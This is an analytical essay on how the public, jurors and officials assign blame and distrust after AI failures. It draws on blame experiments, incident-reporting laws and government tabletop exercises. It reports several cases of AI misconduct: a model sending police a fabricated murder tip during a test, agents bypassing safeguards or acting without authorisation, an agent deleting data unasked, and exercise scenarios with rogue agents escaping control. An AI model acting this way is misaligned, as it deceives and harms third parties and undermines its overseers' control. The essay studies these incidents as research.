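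A smaller case shows how easily AI's role in an incident could go unnoticed. During an internal test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (2026). People have long sent police false tips, so a detective who found that this one was false would naturally have suspected a liar or a crank.

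### The incidents nobody has explained in public

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Probe Tens of Thousands of AI Agent Incidents* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed safeguards or acted without authorisation. If there were 20,000 incidents and the public knew the details of 100, it would know the details of half a percent. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays that most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and asks about the rest.

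Counts of public reports can rise because people are paying more attention, even if incidents aren't becoming more common. The Loss of Control Observatory collects reports of AI systems escaping their users' control. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The Hugging Face intrusion became news that month, so some of the rise may have come from people looking harder, as they did with the windshield pits in Bellingham.

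As with the older accidents, the well-known cases don't reliably show how often people wrongly blame AI or overlook its role, because the press covers disputes but rarely covers first explanations that were correct. In most of these cases the first account served the interests of whoever gave it, but OpenAI's admission and Grigorev's self-criticism were exceptions.

A much larger failure might also change who gets blamed. A distracted operator seems enough to explain one death on a dark road. If a payment system failed for a week and people died, one engineer's careless approval might seem too small a cause, and the public might instead blame the developer, the government or a foreign state. No AI failure so far has been large enough to show whether blame would still fall on the nearest human, the pattern known as the moral crumple zone. Nor has any shown whether a developer would come forward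 within five days, as OpenAI did, if its model had killed people and admitting it could ruin the company.

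## Experiments on blame and distrust after an AI failure

Researchers have used experiments to study whom people blame when a person and a machine both contribute to harm, and how far one AI failure makes people distrust other AI systems. They write a short story about a failure, called a vignette, change one detail for a random half of the readers, and compare the two groups' answers. This lets them test how a single detail affects blame, which they can't do with past failures because nobody can rerun the Uber crash with a second operator in the car. However, the readers know that nobody has really died, and the story usually tells them exactly what happened.

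### Human and automated drivers

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) asked Americans about a car that kills a pedestrian while a person and a machine share control. One drives, and the other monitors and can take over. In some stories, the driver steers safely and the monitor wrongly takes over. In the first two experiments, participants judging these stories gave the one that made the mistake about 60 points more blame than the other on a 100-point scale, with little difference between person and machine.

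In other stories, both the person and the machine failed, as in the Uber crash. The main driver headed for the pedestrian and the monitor did nothing. Participants blamed the person more than the machine in these stories, but the size of the gap varied widely.

| Experiment | Participants | Extra blame for the person, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short stories | 786, recruited online | 16.9 |
| 2. Short stories | 382, recruited online | 17.5 |
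| 3. The car must hit either one person or five | 389, recruited online | 3.6 |
| 4. Mock newspaper articles | 375, recruited online | 10.7 |
| 5. Mock newspaper articles | 2,000, nationally representative | 2.6 |

The last two experiments used the same kind of article, so the drop in the gap from 10.7 to 2.6 points probably comes from asking a more typical group of Americans. That group's average rating was about 67 for the machine and 69 for the person. Awad and colleagues warn that the public may be too lenient towards faulty machines, but such a small gap is weak support for that.

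A year later, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) seemed to find the opposite. Participants, 198 in one experiment and 317 in another, read about crashes in which the car's only driver was either a person or a machine. Both made the same mistake, but participants blamed the machine more. The test results imply a fairly small gap of about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average). The difficulty of the situation mattered much more. In the second experiment, average blame for a crash fell from 73 out of 100 in simple situations to 47 in complex ones.

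The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Awad and colleagues had participants divide their attention between two drivers in one car, while Franklin and colleagues compared separate groups who each judged a lone driver. In Awad and colleagues' second experiment, participants rated a machine at 76 when it drove alone and at 60 when it drove the same way but a person was supposed to be monitoring it. The machine seems to receive less blame when a human could have intervened.

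Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report, in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, that people hold drivers responsible even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. This is experimental support for the moral crumple zone. In the payment failure, an engineer who had clicked "approve" on 200 of the agent's changes that week would probably get the blame for the one that broke the system, even if no engineer could have checked them all. The national sample did not read a story about a machine driving alone, so we can't tell from it whether this effect is also smaller in the general public.

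### How much the machine decided

In the experiments by Carro and Lagnado described earlier, participants blamed the user most when the user had ordered an AI system to hack bank accounts, and the AI most when it had chosen to hack on its own. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how people judge a human and an AI for the same act.

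| What the party did | Average blame if a person did it | Average blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked because the other said to | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack in order to make the money | 94 | 74 |

The person received 20 to 40 points more blame in every row. The gap was widest for following orders, perhaps because people think a human can refuse an order and an AI system can't. But lone automated drivers received more blame than human drivers, so people don't always go easier on machines. One possible reason for the difference is that the hackers acted deliberately and the drivers made mistakes. People may judge a human more harshly for a deliberate crime because a human understands what a crime is, and a machine more harshly for a mistake because it is supposed to be reliable. No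 experiment here tests that explanation directly.

Experiments with robots also suggest that people blame a robot more when it is presented as autonomous. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, describe a study by Furlough and colleagues in which participants blamed a robot about as much as the surrounding circumstances when the story presented it as non-autonomous, and almost as much as a human when the story presented it as autonomous.

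A company's advertising could therefore affect how much people blame its product. If a developer has spent a year selling an agent as "autonomous", customers may not accept the argument, after a failure, that the agent is only a tool and the user is at fault. Amazon made roughly that argument about Kiro.

### Adding and removing suspects

In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the story also included the AI's developer. In one version the developer had skipped safety tests, and in the other it had found the danger and released the system anyway. Ratings of the AI barely changed, but ratings of the user fell, especially when the user had asked only for money. Mentioning another party may explain part of the fall, but the story also accused the developer of wrongdoing, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

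In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI system into a language model that planned the hack and a software tool that carried it out. The user still asked only for money, but average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28. The two figures come from separately recruited groups with average ages of about 38 and 45, so differences between the participants could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, an accurate technical briefing that names the model, the tool, the cloud provider and the supplier could reduce blame for the person who gave the instruction, even if nothing in it defends that person.

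Ruling out one party also changes how people divide the blame. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American mock jurors stories about unintended harm, such as an AI system deleting a company's data or scammers cloning a voice to fake a kidnapping. Each juror divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system can't legally bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

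Thirty-six percent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one story. They did so in 37 to 40 percent of verdicts when the deploying company had contributed to the harm, and in 10 to 16 percent when it hadn't. One juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". It made little difference how human-like the jurors considered the AI systems they used every day.

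Three jurors began with the same verdict in a story about a leaked manuscript, but reassigned the AI's 15 percent quite differently.

| Verdict | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second verdict, first juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second verdict, second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second verdict, third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

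The first juror treated the company as answerable for its machine, much as an employer answers for an employee. The second kept everyone's shares of fault in the same proportion to one another. The third gave the company less fault than before, though the only new information was that the AI couldn't be at fault. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law deducted the victim's own share, the second juror's change would cost the victim $2,000 and the third juror's would cost $15,000.

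In 73 percent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the fault went to the victim or the user instead of the company. That figure includes jurors like the second one, who only kept the other parties' fault in the same proportions. The victim or user received more than a proportional share in 27 percent of the verdicts.

Under the path model of blame, we would expect the AI's share to go to whoever could have stopped it, but some jurors gave part of that share to the person who had been harmed. After a payment failure, some viewers might blame customers for carrying no cash. But public debate has no obvious equivalent of a judge's instruction, so viewers who want to blame the machine can keep doing so, without having to divide the blame into percentages.

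### Severity, wording and group identity

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) summarizes two earlier experiments with conflicting results on how severity affects blame. In Hong's experiment, 248 participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and blame was higher when the victim died than when the victim survived. Stuart and Kneer had 513 participants judge risky decisions by a person, a corporation or an AI. When the decision caused harm, participants blamed the AI less than the person or the corporation, and less than they blamed it when no harm followed. Stuart and Kneer think that a bad outcome makes people look for a human who can answer for it.

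If Hong's result held for much larger disasters, people would blame the machine more as the death toll rose, whereas they would blame its makers more if Stuart and Kneer's result held. Neither experiment comes close to showing which would happen, because the worst outcome in Hong's stories was a single death.

Many critics worry that describing AI in human terms leads people to blame the machine instead of its makers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 American adults. For the main comparison, participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half read a version that used human terms, saying for example that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other half read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants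 ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies.

The human-like wording made little or no difference to the rankings when the researchers combined the results for both technologies. For language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive about whether the wording changed how much responsibility people assigned to users and to the AI itself. A separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. They became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but again showed no sign of shifting responsibility towards users or developers.

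These results make it less likely that a few human-like verbs in a news story would change whom people blame. But the texts explained how AI works and didn't describe the failures that participants judged. The wording of a first report, such as one saying that an agent "decided" to delete something, could still matter, because it may be the reader's only evidence of how much the machine did by itself.

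Stedtler and Leventi suggest that blame for a robot could extend to a group of people. Many voice assistants have female voices and do work that people associate with women. They argue that when such a machine makes mistakes, users could transfer their irritation, or their expectation of an apology, to real women. They cite evidence that people's behaviour towards robots can carry over to humans, but their paper is a philosophical argument and includes no experiment on blame. A payment agent with no voice or face would also be a poor test of the idea.

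### How far distrust spreads

An agent's failure at one company might make people suspicious of AI at another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) compared this spillover with the suspicion that follows a human error, in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In the first, participants read a news article based on a real case in Arkansas, where a disabled woman's care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

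Participants expected the second algorithm to fail more than they expected the second person to, by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7, or 0.36 standard deviations. Longoni and colleagues found gaps of nearly the same size in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In a later experiment, they told all 502 participants that 35 to 40 percent of benefit calculations were inaccurate, so that everyone started from the same base rate, and the gap grew to 0.55 standard deviations.

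The researchers favor the explanation that people think algorithms are much alike. Participants agreed more strongly that algorithms in different states were similar than that employees in different states were, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap. Scores on a test of AI knowledge made no difference. When the researchers told participants that the systems doing this work probably had little in common, the gap disappeared.

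Generalising in this way can be reasonable when organisations share a model. A customer who hears that a widely used model broke a payment system has good reason to worry about a hospital that uses it too. The worry would be misplaced only if the hospital in fact used a different model or the fault lay in how the payment company had set up its agent, and few customers could find out whether either was true. Generalising is less justified across American agencies because, as Longoni and colleagues point out, they buy or build their systems separately, so a fault in Arkansas's system is weak evidence of one in Kentucky's.

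The first experiments also lacked a control group that had not read about a failure. They show that people distrust a second algorithm more than a second person, but not how much trust a failure destroys. Some participants may have expected worse from algorithms before they read anything.

Manoli and colleagues compared reactions to chatbots and humans. Their 720 participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that either followed normal procedures or deliberately installed malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants, or human personal assistants, were to behave badly in general. On a scale from 1 to 7, the sabotage raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant,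 so the experiment found spillover but no clear evidence that it was greater for AI than for people.

In a second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant was called Ezal, and the questions were about all AIs and all humans. Ezal's sabotage damaged the reputation of AIs but not of humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. The comparison seems unfair, though, because people have met thousands of other people and are human themselves, so they learn nothing new about humanity from one dishonest human assistant. They know much less about AI systems, so one bad example can reasonably change their minds more.

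The results for the individual assistant are also less clear than Manoli and colleagues suggest. In their first experiment, the sabotage raised the human's average rating for bad behaviour by 2.6 points and the chatbot's by 1.9, yet they write that participants judged the chatbot more harshly. They report that participants in the second experiment judged the AI less harshly than the human. People can apparently blame a particular machine less than a person and still become more suspicious of other machines.

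The company may also fare better when an algorithm, rather than a person, is responsible. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, studied how consumers respond when an algorithm's error harms a brand. A Journal of Marketing press release about the study, *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), reports that people were more forgiving of failing algorithms than of failing humans, and less negative when the algorithm had technological supervision. This is compatible with Longoni and colleagues' findings, since people can forgive the brand that made the mistake and still expect other algorithms to make it too. A payment company could gain from blaming its AI agent while the rest of the AI industry lost trust.

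The type of mistake can also affect how far people generalise from it. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study which found that people infer too much when AI fails at something humans find easy. A person who can't add two numbers is probably bad at accounting, but an AI system may fail at an easy task and still do hard ones well. If a payment agent confused "approve" with "reject", people might conclude that it was useless at everything, although the mistake would be weak evidence about its other work.

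An AI failure can also reduce confidence in government, even when the government didn't build the system. In a 2022 study, Ryan Shandler and Miguel Alberto Gomez combined a survey experiment with evidence from a real ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf, and concluded that cyberattacks undermine public confidence in government. An AI incident might do the same if people think officials should have prevented it. But an attack by outsiders may also make people rally behind their government, which they are less likely to do when a licensed product fails.

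It is unknown how long any of this distrust lasts. Participants in these experiments answered within minutes of reading about the failure, and nobody asked them again a month later. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it give bad advice, and turned away from it more than from a human adviser who had erred. The exception was an algorithm that could learn. This is a guess, but evidence that engineers had found and fixed the fault might also limit the distrust.

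### What a typical effect means for 100 people

In a nationally representative experiment by Longoni and colleagues, 300 participants read that either an algorithm or a person had miscalculated benefits, then rated how likely another algorithm or another person was to make a similar mistake in Arkansas. The average rating was 4.81 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the person, with standard deviations of 1.52 and 1.47, which is a gap of 0.35 standard deviations. Both averages were above the scale's midpoint of 4.

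If 100 people read each version and their answers follow a bell curve, about 70 would answer above the midpoint of 4 for the algorithm and about 58 for the person. The share above the midpoint is Φ((average − 4) / standard deviation), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. This is Φ(0.53) for the algorithm and Φ(0.20) for the person.

So about 12 more people in every 100 would lean towards expecting another mistake because the first one came from an algorithm. Of the rest, 58 would have expected one after a human error too, and 30 wouldn't expect one in either case. If we picked one reader at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would be more pessimistic about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if the versions had the same effect. By the same calculation, in the experiment with the largest gap, 89 people in 100 would lean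 towards expecting another mistake after an algorithm's error and 73 after a human's, a difference of 16.

A shift of 12 people in 100 would be easy to see in a national poll and could decide a close vote on banning AI agents from banks, but it would be hard to notice among friends or in a shop queue. Most people who distrusted the next system would have distrusted it whatever had failed in the first one.

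### When people dispute the cause

All these experiments leave out finding out who did what, the hardest part of a real incident. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, gave their jurors one-line statements of who had contributed to the harm, and excluded anyone who failed the questions about those statements in both stories. A minister's audience would have no such statements. The developer might tell them that the company had set the agent's permissions wrongly, while the company might say that the model had ignored those permissions.

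Awad and colleagues mention two more differences. Real reports contain distressing details that can skew people's judgments, and people hear the opinions of commentators and community leaders before they make up their minds. Franklin and colleagues expect this influence to magnify small differences in opinion. If slightly more than half of a person's friends blame the machine, that person may go along with them, and the next person may do the same.

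The questions can also suggest answers to people. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people about language models. Only about a third mentioned any bad behaviour when she asked general questions about what the models are and how people use them, but participants readily gave examples once she asked how AI can be bad. A questionnaire that lists "the AI system" among the suspects, like the form on which 36 percent of mock jurors blamed the machine, may therefore find more blame for AI than people would have expressed unprompted.

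*Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, by Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, comes closer to the first hour of an incident. Its 2,647 participants judged accidents, and they blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers when they had no details of what had happened. This suggests that people would at first blame a suspected AI system more than a suspected person, and that details might later reduce that blame. But the participants knew who or what had been driving, while in the payment failure people wouldn't know whether the agent had been involved.

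Uncertainty about the facts could affect blame much more than any general tendency to go easier on humans or on machines. Suppose a log entry is disputed, and viewers can't tell whether staff ordered the agent to rewrite the approval rules or the agent chose to do so itself. Suppose also that they average Carro and Lagnado's blame ratings for the two versions, weighted by how likely each seems. A viewer who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the agent chose would give the staff 80 points of blame and the agent 52. At 80 percent, the same viewer would give the staff 57 and the agent 69. That shifts the staff's blame by about 22 points, while the gap between human and machine in Awad and colleagues' national sample was under 3. The comparison is only suggestive, because people don't really calculate like this and hacking isn't a coding error.

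The effect of perceived autonomy should therefore carry over to a real incident, because it depends on what people believe about the machine, whether or not they are right. The tendency to reassign blame when someone adds or removes a suspect should also carry over, since officials and companies do this in their statements. A general claim that people blame AI either more or less than humans doesn't carry over, because the direction of the difference changes between experiments and the best national estimate is close to zero.

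In a real incident, distrust would probably spread to other AI agents too, but this would depend on what the public believed had caused the failure, not on what investigators found. People would become warier of other agents if officials wrongly blamed the agent involved, but not if officials blamed an engineer for what was really a fault in the model.

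## What officials would know, and what exercises have shown

Whether officials blame the right party depends first on what others have told them. At 10:40 the minister, like shoppers, knows only that cards have stopped working. The payment company has logs of the agent's change, and the model's developer has the rest of the evidence, perhaps in another country. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require AI companies to report some incidents, but none guarantees that the minister will get a report before the broadcast.

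### Deadlines in days

The EU entries below follow the AI Act as amended in July 2026, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). California's deadlines come from the copy of the statute on the legal site Counsel Stack, and New York's from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it, and who else may see it |
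|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "high-risk" AI system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after the company becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | A national authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems; confidentiality rules apply |
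| California, SB 53 | One of the most advanced models escapes control and injures someone, causes a catastrophe as the law defines it, or deceives its developer in a way that makes one more likely; or someone steals a model and injury follows | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another suitable authority in urgent cases; exempt from public-records requests |
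| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

Of these three duties, only California's has much effect in December 2026. New York's begins on 1 January 2027. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it seems to have almost nothing to apply to yet, because the amendments delayed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). The delayed rules start in December 2027 for uses such as running a power grid, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate EU reporting duty.

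Suppose the payment system fails on a Monday morning and the developer learns immediately that its agent was involved. California's urgent reporting deadline would fall on Tuesday morning, the EU's shortest on Wednesday, New York's on Thursday, and the ordinary deadlines 15 days after the failure. Public statements and false reports can come much sooner. During the November ground stop, two cabinet secretaries spoke publicly within 90 minutes of the first instability. After the Iberian blackout, the fake CNN article appeared in 23 minutes.

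The 72-hour reporting period may also start late. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the act as the governor first signed it in December 2025, says the period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that is still unsure whether its model was involved could therefore lawfully stay silent.

Legislators didn't design these deadlines for a minister who has an hour to prepare. A later report can contain better evidence, and a company can still phone the government the same morning. The EU accepts an incomplete first report, and California lets developers amend theirs. But California's form covers only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally, so a developer could complete it correctly without saying what caused the incident.

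The public will learn even less. California's officials may pass reports to the governor, legislators and the federal government, but CalMatters (2025) reported that companies' trade secrets may be blacked out even in those copies. From 2027 the state will produce a yearly summary that names no company. Secrecy may make companies more candid, but it also prevents anyone outside government from comparing a minister's explanation with what the developer reported.

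While a company investigates an incident, the EU law requires it to tell the authorities before changing a high-risk system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case, the regulator learned too late that the developer had already updated the model. This rule would have required the developer to warn the regulator first, but it would not have let the regulator block the update.

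### Failures that nobody has to report

The payment failure might not trigger any of the three laws. The EU's list of high-risk uses covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, and an agent that edits payment code probably isn't such a component. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, crime by an autonomous AI system or loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A patch that clashes with an older system isn't a loss of control. The minister could therefore face a national failure caused by AI that no AI company is legally required to report.

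In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps of this kind. They devised eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten documented incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two for a lesser alert, and three for neither. The first criterion is whether AI was a causal factor. Gomez and colleagues sensibly attach a confidence level to the answer, but someone still has to judge whether AI was a cause before the incident can be escalated.

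They also found that the EU and Californian laws mostly apply only once harm is confirmed. A developer may see thieves copying a dangerous model but be unable to see what they do with it. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies immediately report a short list of such events, as countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. They wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and tested the criteria against them on paper, so their results can show where a rule's wording fails but not how many incidents regulators would miss.

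EU rules on computer failures at financial firms avoid the problem by basing reports on effects. Their thresholds include more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected, and an outage of more than 24 hours. A payment company can count affected customers on the first morning without knowing whether its AI agent was at fault. Officials would learn from such a report how bad the failure was, and could tell the public, but they would not learn whether AI had caused it. The rules also require firms to group incidents that share a root cause. That would help to expose a faulty model used by several banks, but not one used by a bank, an airline and a hospital.

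Companies also have to classify a failure before they understand it. *Expect the unexpected*, a set of slides by Kumakaw, a manager at Google, separates cybersecurity incidents such as malware, AI incidents such as harmful output, and cybersecurity incidents in which AI multiplies the damage. If an agent deletes approval rules, the incident could belong to any of these categories, depending on whether the agent misread its task or obeyed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file. The engineers called first will probably look for the kind of fault they know best.

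Hearing that an attacker used AI may not help officials much either. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that governments can now assume AI was used for most purposes, and that how much capability it added and what effects it had matter more. If nearly all attackers use AI, officials can infer almost nothing from its use about who the attackers are or whether the attack would have failed without it.

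### An attack without an author

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might reason when they don't know who or what is attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

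Their first briefing described a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

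All four groups discussed who was responsible, because their preferred response depended on it. If China was responsible, participants saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had acted alone, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks and stop it spreading. They did not think they could pursue all three responses at once. A government that wrongly blamed China would therefore spend the first week confronting a country whose help it needed.

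Participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, cutting off data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. Suspending the payment agent at 10:45 is a smaller measure of the same kind.

Participants leaned towards more aggressive action because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, and some of the preventive steps they considered would themselves cause disruption. Officials know least about who carried out the last attack and whether another is coming in the first hours, so the pressure to act forcefully would be strongest when they were most likely to have the wrong target.

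The groups wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, trace its owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Many noted that most people with these skills work in the private sector. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. Participants thought that setting up a private channel to China in advance would help the two governments coordinate against a rogue AI system.

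Two groups discussed the public, and both agreed that the government needed effective messages. In the first half they focused on preventing panic, which disaster research suggests is rarer than officials expect. In the second half they disagreed about what to ask people to do. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying machines that the AI might control, while others thought this would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

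The exercise belonged to a series called Day After AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. Participants therefore had a strong hint that AI would matter, but they still had to consider China and terrorists. Real officials wouldn't have that hint, so they would probably take longer to suspect AI. Smith and colleagues don't report how many participants favoured each suspect, so we can't tell from the exercise how often officials would blame the wrong one for an attack.

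### A model the government had paid for

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

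The officials knew from the start that criminals were using the model, so they didn't have to find the culprit. Instead, they argued about when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis. They had no agreed threshold, so they spent time debating this when they could have been responding to the attacks. They were also unsure whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries.

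This debate about thresholds affects what the public hears. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, examines how an AI crisis might lead to international cooperation. According to a Chatham House summary, framing determines whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or as a bigger threat requiring exceptional measures. Officials therefore have a reason to describe a faulty patch as an AI crisis if they want new powers, or a real crisis as a technical fault if they dread the disruption.

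In the European exercises, officials had a further reason to play down AI's role. Acting against the developer of FlowGPT meant harming a company in which the state had invested and admitting that the government had supervised it badly. Officials also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on a risk assessment from the developer, which had even more to lose. Officials and the developer would both have been better off if the public had blamed only the criminals. The participants' remedy was to use public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information from developers.

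The officials concluded that specific, practical information for the people most exposed was more useful than broad warnings or silence. This is plausible, but it was the opinion of people playing ministers, and nobody in the exercise received a warning.

### False explanations after other emergencies

*Adding Fuel to the Fire*, a British study by Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald, examined how AI affects what people believe after an emergency. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published it in February 2026. The three researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and universities, and simulated a security incident driven by AI, according to Horton (2026), *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*. They identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in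 which AI had helped to spread false or inflammatory material.

These included terrorist attacks, murders and wars, so the study is mostly about AI spreading false explanations of things people had done. In July 2024, after an attacker murdered three girls in Southport, England, a website called Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reports that someone had set up the site through a service that advertises AI-written content as a source of passive income. Riots followed. A parliamentary inquiry said the lack of facts about the suspect had created "a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". The false name might have spread just as far if a person had typed it, so the case is stronger evidence of the harm done by official silence than of the harm done by AI.

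AI can also distort genuine evidence. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was shot in the United States in September 2025, the FBI released blurry pictures of a suspect, and people online used AI tools to sharpen them. Stockwell (2026) writes in *Riot Starter* that the tools invented details and in some versions changed the shape of the suspect's face. Grok named an innocent person as the killer. If a company published part of its agent's log, people would probably ask a chatbot to fill in the missing lines and share the result as though it were the real log.

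The CETaS researchers want the British government to set thresholds for responding to false AI content after a crisis, and to agree in advance how AI companies will share data. They also want chatbots to warn users that their answers are unreliable while an incident is unfolding. An AI company can usually help as an outsider after a terrorist attack, but during an AI incident the company with the most useful data might also be under suspicion. A government that relied on that company's help would have to explain why it trusted the company.

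CETaS also worked with the British think tank Demos on workshops in which experts considered several invented crises. Tech Policy Press' *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* describes one similar to the payment failure. A panic hits the banks for unclear reasons, customers can't see their records, phone lines are down, and fake reports spread online. By evening the financial system is heading for collapse. That ending was invented, so the scenario can help planners find weak points but can't show that false reports would bring down a bank.

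### What a two-hour exercise can measure

Exercises are good at revealing missing roles and channels. If former senior officials can't say who can shut down a particular kind of robot, or how to reach the companies that make it, the same gap will probably exist in a real emergency. The American and European exercises both found that officials would depend on companies for technical facts. That agreement is some evidence for the finding, although RAND organised both exercises and used the same basic method. The note-takers in the American exercise were looking for capabilities and plans that the government lacked, so they were bound to find some.

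Four runs are too few to support percentages. Even if all four American groups had suspected China first, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of such groups that would do so would be about 40 to 100 percent. That result would still be compatible with most such groups suspecting someone else first.

Participants also didn't have to work out the correct answer themselves. After one week, as scheduled, a briefer told them that AI agents were responsible, and nobody had to decide whether to believe it. In a real incident, the finding might come from a developer with a reason to hide its own mistakes, or from one agency while another still blamed China. If the president had already accused China on television, the government would also have to retract the accusation, which participants who changed their minds in the second half did not have to do.

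Exercises also can't show how officials would behave after three nights without sleep, with relatives in the affected city and their own jobs at risk. Nor can they show how the public would react, because no members of the public take part and the organisers decide how the public reacts in the scenario.

A different design could measure how often people blame the wrong cause. Organisers could give many teams the same first briefing, randomly assign each team a true cause, and ask every participant at fixed times how likely each possible cause is. Some teams would discover that a storage unit had failed, with no attack or AI fault involved. With enough teams, researchers could compare participants' stated confidence with how often they were right. Participants still wouldn't face real danger, but the exercise would no longer reward them for expecting AI to be the cause.

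### Acting before the cause is known

Several proposals would let governments contain an incident before investigators understand it. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have a government agency coordinate emergency containment if necessary, and then give the agency access to the AI system to investigate the cause. Chatham House suggests that the United Nations' technology office could write protocols for cross-border incidents in advance, so that countries wouldn't have to negotiate them during a crisis. But in September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the British government lacked the legal powers it would need to step in during an AI emergency, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

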